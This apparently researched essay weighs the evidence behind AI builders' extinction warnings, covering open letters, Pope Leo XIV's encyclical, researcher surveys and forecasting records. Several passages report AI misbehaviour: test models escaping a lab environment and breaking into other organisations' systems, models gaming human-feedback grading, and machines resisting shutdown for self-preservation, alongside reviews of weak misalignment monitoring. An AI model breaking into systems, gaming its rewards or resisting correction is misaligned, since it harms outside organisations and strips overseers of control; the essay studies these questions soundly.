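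The signers asked the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The companies believe they may be close to this, and the signers saw "a real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought they might be about to start the explosion Good had described. They added that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

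The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Stan makes this point, but it was easy to miss. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN, presented the letter as a plea to the government to slow AI development. The signers also did not propose a ban, specify a capability at which the tools should come into use, or promise anything on behalf of their employers. Their statement does not use the word "extinction".

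Seventy-six signers added personal comments, which differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google focused on governance and the public interest, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The signatures show that more than a thousand people inside the industry wanted the option of slowing down, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

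OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. ABC7 reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. It also reports that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and broken into another company's systems. On the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast interview that it might be necessary to pace development.

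The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either of the statements that demanded a halt, in March 2023 and October 2025. They did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which required no immediate action from them. That fits the hype reading, but it also fits the explanation in *Pacing the Frontier* that no company will stop while its rivals carry on. Bengio and Russell, who did not run AI companies, signed all of the first four statements.

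### The warnings of autumn 2026

Most of the public had paid little attention to these warnings. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a post by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views in September 2026, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss their "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios listed figures that researchers and company leaders had been giving for some time, including Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and Amodei's 25% that things go "really, really badly". These two estimates are not directly comparable, since things could go very badly without human extinction.

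Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same month, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He is hard to assign to a camp because he took part in the theorists' discussions for years and also helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback that companies use to make chatbots helpful.

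That method can fail in the same way as Wiener's bottle factory. Training rewards a model for scoring well, so it can learn to game the grading instead of helping people. The builders also offered no remedy for more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, as Axios reported.

### The pope and the campaigners

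Religious leaders were early to raise the ordinary harms of AI, and had begun discussing the technology well before the heads of the leading labs signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) dates the Vatican's conversations with technology executives back nearly a decade. In 2020 the Vatican's academy for bioethics issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM, on subjects such as transparency, fairness and privacy.

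The Catholic Church was slower to write about losing control to AI. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence issued under Pope Francis, uses the phrase "existential risk". The passage quoted by Independent Catholic News is about autonomous weapons that could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. The magazine Compact quotes another Church document on the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work), which "risk escaping human control". According to Compact, the Franciscan ethicist Paolo Benanti, who advised Francis on AI, opposes building superintelligence at all.

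Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, almost entirely to AI. He signed it on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarizes the fear as a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The Week's *AI* (2026), a digest of press comment on the 42,300-word text, mentions unemployment, environmental damage, workers reduced to "cogs in a machine" and lethal decisions handed over to AI.

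Extinction is not one of Pope Leo's main themes. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) faults him for never discussing AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, and finds his language softer than that of *Antiqua et nova*. His remedy for job losses includes retraining, which the reviewer thinks would be useless if AI companies achieve their goals. One reader replied that nobody knows whether AI's progress will level off, and that Leo might have done more harm than good by repeating warnings many people consider hyperbolic.

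Leo's comments at the launch, reported by OSV News (2026), help to explain these priorities. He said that the encyclical was "born from listening", including to enthusiastic technology leaders, worried parents and teachers, and people troubled by weapons that almost nobody can govern. He had also heard about algorithms that block access to healthcare and jobs based on prejudiced data. Parents and teachers were prominent in the campaign against comics too, but the pope's list covers harms that AI was already doing to workers, patients and people in war zones.

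Commentators disagreed about whether Leo was an alarmist. In The Week's digest, Barton Swaim of the *Wall Street Journal* calls him a "doomer", while Matthew Walther, in the *New York Times*, complains that the lesson of Babel was not to build the tower at all. Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, reads the encyclical as an answer to the "secular apocalypses" of AI culture. UnHerd (2026) praises Leo for denying that AI is intelligent in the human sense, and for entering a debate that had been "largely defined by the people selling the stuff". The last two readings fit the text better than Swaim's because Leo, like Jefferson in 1949, worries more about what people lose by treating machines as minds than about what such minds might do to them.

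Pope Leo XIV, however, engaged with the people building AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, spoke at the launch. In his own speech there, the pope thanked Olah and accepted his invitation to "walk together" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026). Transformer's reviewer thought Olah had been clearer than the pope about the need to share AI's wealth across the world.

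In August Pope Leo warned of "economic colonialism", as reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026). He was ahead of many politicians on slowing AI down. Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that he was talking about a pause long before the uproar of September. Those remarks don't show that he shares Hinton's view, because a person can want a pause for the sake of workers or peace without expecting extinction.

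Campaigners have merged the two concerns anyway. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* discusses the encyclical and urges readers to write to their elected officials and sign the statement on prohibiting superintelligence. PauseAI fits Becker's description of a moral entrepreneur rather well, since it exists to make the public see a danger and get the authorities to control it. But it took its central fear from the theorists and builders of AI.

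### The politicians

Some politicians responded within months of the 2023 statements. In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes, and acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Senator Bernie Sanders came to AI largely through labour issues. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. By September 2026, according to Axios, he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

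Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, worked to limit AI regulation in 2025. He championed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 to 1. He then introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, arguing that heavy regulation would help China win the AI race.

### What the order of events implies

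Warnings about losing control to AI have generally come first from early scientists, then from outside theorists, then from builders, and finally from clergy and politicians. By contrast, editors, parents and churches led the campaign against comics. For the years since 2023, this history supports the second premise of the builders' argument. But it counts against the idea that builders found the danger in their laboratories and then told the world, because the main argument was published before the systems they are worried about existed.

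That leaves two explanations: builders may have absorbed the belief from the theorists around them, or they may have found that their own systems were starting to fit the argument. The timing somewhat supports the second explanation for Hinton and Bengio. Both signed the mild letter of 2015, so they knew of the concern, but neither became a prominent voice of alarm until 2023. Hinton said that year that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. The new systems apparently alarmed him when exposure to the argument had not. Still, fear of AI also became fashionable in 2023 as ChatGPT made the technology famous, so the dates alone cannot rule out social influence.

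The late arrivals add little evidence about extinction, because Sanders relies on Hinton, and Leo's conclusions, though more independent, are mostly about work, war and dignity. Leo could be right about all of those even if AI never threatens human survival.

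## How many AI researchers share the alarm

Petitions show how many people agree with a statement, but not how many of their colleagues would refuse to sign it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted to one online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. If one in a hundred of them expected a catastrophe, they could produce a longer list of names than *Pacing the Frontier*.

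Surveys can show what share of AI researchers are alarmed, but two of the largest seem to conflict. In one, at least half of the researchers gave AI a 5% chance or more of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3.4% of answers to a question about researchers' greatest worry mentioned existential risk. Journalists used the first figure in headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and the second survey's researchers offer theirs as a corrective to that kind of talk.

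### A 5% chance of catastrophe

The higher figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that studies where AI is heading. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in the past year. They typically paid respondents $50, and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

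Almost everyone answered a question about the long-run effect of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such AI would exist one day, they divided 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

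| Question | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

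The means are higher than the medians (the middle answers) because a minority of respondents gave very high figures, so quoting 16% as the typical researcher's view overstates it.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI overall. This is partly because people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give at least 10%. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the two questions, which could be chance. It is safer to say that between about two-fifths and a half of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

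Despite such estimates, about two-thirds (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster. More than half (55%) thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But 54% thought the problem Stuart Russell had described, of machines that do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety, up from 49% in 2016.

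The surveys show little sign of a sudden scare among AI researchers. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT made AI famous and the heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction. The forecast date for a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task also moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean probability for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, when it should have risen if publicity had spread the fear through the field. Grace had added four publication venues to the original two, which might have hidden a rise, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

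### A 3.4% share of the worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London distrust forecasts of this kind. They think asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of the authors they had identified. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. Their published response rate of 7.6% also counts people who started the survey but didn't finish. One of their questions was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

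The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. More people said that hype about AI worried them most.

How the coders defined their categories partly determines how small the concern looks. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0%) wrote about controlling AI or aligning it with human values. Others named advanced AI in general (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) or the loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk still gives only 12%, and that is an upper limit because some answers may be counted more than once. At that limit, worries about advanced AI and its control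 were about as common as worries about malicious use.

### How both figures can be true

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. Even in Grace's survey, run by an organisation that O'Donovan and colleagues describe as focused on existential risk, respondents did not put that risk first. About half of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In that group, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

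A critic could say that the two answers are still hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing everyone alive means about 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. Someone who believed the 5% and compared dangers by multiplying probability by harm would name extinction first. Either many researchers do not compare dangers this way, or their 5% loosely means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Probably both are true. Plenty of people accept that a nuclear war could happen in their lifetime and would still name something else if asked what worried them most. The surveys therefore support the modest conclusion that most researchers do not put extinction first, though many give it a probability that is not negligible.

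### Wording, refusals and the choice of people

Some researchers objected to Grace's questions before seeing any results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of how the survey framed the subject.

The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. Grace's respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In work connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, researchers showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were nearly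 a million times lower.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that a person who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people who wrote 5% meant a tiny probability, but a weaker one to the suggestion that they are not firmly committed to their numbers. Grace herself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. UCL's question has a bias of its own, since it asks for "one thing" and a person who fears both unemployment and extinction has to choose between them.

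Most of the people invited to either survey never replied. If those who fear AI were more likely to reply, the 5% median is too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace points out that her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so there can't have been many committed safety researchers among them. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was also 5%.

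Refusals like Dietterich's would also push the figure up. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she thinks that is too high. If it is right, all of these people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble those who replied, then these refusals would add eight or nine answers of 0% for every 100 people invited, since 85 of the 100 did not take part. The median for everyone invited would then be the answer about 45% of the way up the actual responses, ranked from lowest to highest, which is still 5% by AI Impacts' figures.

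So refusals on that scale cannot explain the 5%. But one of Grace's best defences, that people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, also means that the number probably doesn't come from anything respondents learned by building AI. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The median was lower in a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. That survey had a response rate of 20%, and its median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

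Who is asked matters more than most of these details. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, mostly leaders and thinkers in that field. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Many had presumably chosen the work because they already took the danger seriously.

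A month later, Harvard hosted a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience a version of Grace's question. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to 70%. The initial estimate was already twice the specialists' and ten times the typical published researcher's. Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the figure, but most people would not attend such a talk unless the subject already interested them.

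Both large surveys are weak evidence of what the staff of frontier labs think, though those staff have given many of the recent warnings. At least three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Karanam reports that existential risk was about equally common as a top worry in academia and industry, and Grace found medians of at least 5% in both. But "industry" includes people who use AI to sort insurance claims, whose opinions are a poor guide to those of people who train the most capable models.

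### Two camps of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation without anyone building them in.

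The division was less clear on practical questions. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Some people must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts better.

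That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about some standard technical ideas in machine learning, which counts against the view that alarm grows with technical knowledge. The evidence is thin, though, because only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was affiliated with.

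### Yann LeCun and other dissenters

Yann LeCun is the best-known builder in the first camp. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. According to Field, he considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. A novice can't choose between him and Hinton on credentials alone, so their reasons have to count for more.

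Some of LeCun's reasons concern what present AI can do. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and can't really plan. He thinks making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, and has often compared them unfavourably with a house cat. Many researchers shared part of this view. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the association that Dietterich once led, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

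This part of the case has held up worst. Kestin and Soares note that by March 2026, AI systems had shown enough ability to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and had made new contributions to theoretical physics. LeCun could correctly answer that mathematics requires no understanding of the physical world, but a system that is bad at physical tasks could still do great damage through computers.

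LeCun's other argument does not depend on the state of the technology. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Humans have it because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, they wrote, and a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Russell replies with an argument known as instrumental convergence. A robot can't fetch coffee once people have switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them even without any urge to dominate.

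LeCun does not deny that a badly designed machine might behave like this. He expects engineers to notice and add safeguards, much as they made jet engines reliable through long testing and correction. He and Russell disagree mainly about whether people will get the chance to correct their mistakes. Engineers could learn from each failed jet engine because a jet engine cannot resist being fixed. Russell fears a system capable enough to resist correction, in which case people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

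Other dissenters put more weight on timing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, once compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he thinks some people gain by spreading the fear. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers see AI this way too. Their results support that as a description of researchers' worries, but can't show whether AI will behave like earlier technologies.

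### Researchers and the public

Researchers are much less worried than the public about AI as a whole. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and a separate sample of US adults in 2024, and published the results in April 2025. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

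The British comparison is similar. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics poll of the British public, 28% saw more risks than benefits. The researchers differed from the public mostly in expecting more good from AI. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms, but 36% of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

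In Pew's polls, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. After the warnings of September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents to one poll saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

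*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. People can say that AI is moving too fast without expecting it to kill anyone. A Minnesota truck driver, for example, told the reporters that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

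These results narrow the second premise of the builders' argument. Many ordinary researchers take the fear of extinction somewhat seriously. But the average builder is more hopeful about AI than the average citizen, and anyone who hears only from the famous signatories will overestimate how worried the field is.

The field may have changed since most of these researchers gave their answers. Grace's figures date from October 2023, and UCL's and Pew's from 2024, so none of the respondents to those three surveys had seen the models of 2025 and 2026. Tech Brew points out that UCL's respondents had not yet seen reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon".

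More recent evidence suggests that concern has grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress. The questions differed and the samples may not be comparable, so the size of the change is uncertain.

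## What builders know, and how well they forecast

A professor who studies image recognition and an engineer who has spent months testing an unreleased model are both builders, but they know different things. Builders may know more than outsiders about how present AI systems behave, what unpublished models and test results show, how fast AI will improve, and what society will do with it. A forecast of catastrophe draws on all four kinds of knowledge, and building AI is much better preparation for some than for others.

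### How present systems behave

People who train and test AI see far more of its behaviour than anyone else, including how it acts without the safeguards that companies add before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Only someone with the transcripts could see both what the testers had told the models and what the models then did.

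Anthropic held a record of its own model breaking into someone's system for about seven months before noticing it. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Staff came across those tests in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. One of the tests contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

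Builders also can't always explain the behaviour they observe. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than from rules written by hand. Researchers can interpret only part of the result, so builders understand their models less well than a mechanic understands an engine. They have an advantage in knowing what current models do, though regular users of released models share some of that knowledge. Builders have less of an advantage in explaining why models behave as they do.

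### What the labs keep private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, assesses the company's models as of July 15, including an internal model called "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

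Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

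The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public version would have reassured readers too much about monitoring. The examples did not overturn the reviewers' conclusion, which depended little on monitoring because poor monitoring matters less when the models can't yet do catastrophic damage.

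Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A few days before the review appeared, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that a new arrangement gave METR's researchers access to the company's internal systems.

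METR saw much more in a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

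In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, the company said that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that it might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it might be.

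Yet METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) had objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence that its model could not automate research, because the sample was small and previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, for example, sixteen experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

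Employees of a frontier lab therefore know things that the public doesn't, and some of those things are worrying. But METR read a good deal of one company's private evidence and still judged the present danger low. Most of the builders who warn of extinction are warning about systems more capable than today's, so their warnings depend on forecasts.

### A tournament on extinction

Knowing a subject and forecasting it are different skills. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected thousands of their predictions over the next two decades and found that the typical expert barely did better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Later, he found that a small number of people, many of them amateurs,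 forecast world events consistently well, and he called them superforecasters.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

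The organisers could pay participants for accuracy only on questions that would be settled within a few years. On long-run questions, such as the risk of extinction, they instead rewarded participants for predicting what others would say and for writing persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Months of discussion, with financial rewards for persuading the other side, hardly narrowed the gap.

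One explanation is that the experts understood AI better. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, where it is usually safe to assume that little will change, and that habit may mislead them about a technology without precedent. Another explanation is that people become experts on existential risk because they already fear it. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, a far larger share than among the superforecasters. The extinction forecasts can't show which explanation is right, but the shorter-term questions offer a partial test.

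### Checking the short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

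| Result that AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By Bayes' rule, each of these results favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between 2 and 4. The four results are far from independent, because a single surge in the abilities of language models would raise all four scores. If they were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI's progress better. Because they are not, the combined factor could be much closer to that for a single result. The experts hardly foresaw the Olympiad result either, giving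 it less than one chance in eleven.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who did well on the short-run questions were neither more nor less afraid of extinction than those who did poorly. If the better forecasters had been more worried, that would have been a reason to trust those who worry about the long run.

### Forecasts since ChatGPT

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its participants could not have known how much attention and money would soon go into AI. The institute now runs LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere,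 including his own.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Some of the errors were large. METR measures the longest tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI got there in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

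Builders made perhaps the worst forecasting error of all. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of rapid progress, which the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

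*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, comes closest to testing the forecasts of people who warn of catastrophe. AI kills nearly everyone in one of its two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Their error was still smaller than that of many other forecasters, who had underestimated progress.

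These comparisons are limited because they rest on a few forecasts that Todd chose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores well-known public predictions by whether they came true on time. By August, it had settled five and scored four as misses, including Amodei's claim about how soon AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The two approaches are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but compares well with one that was decades off.

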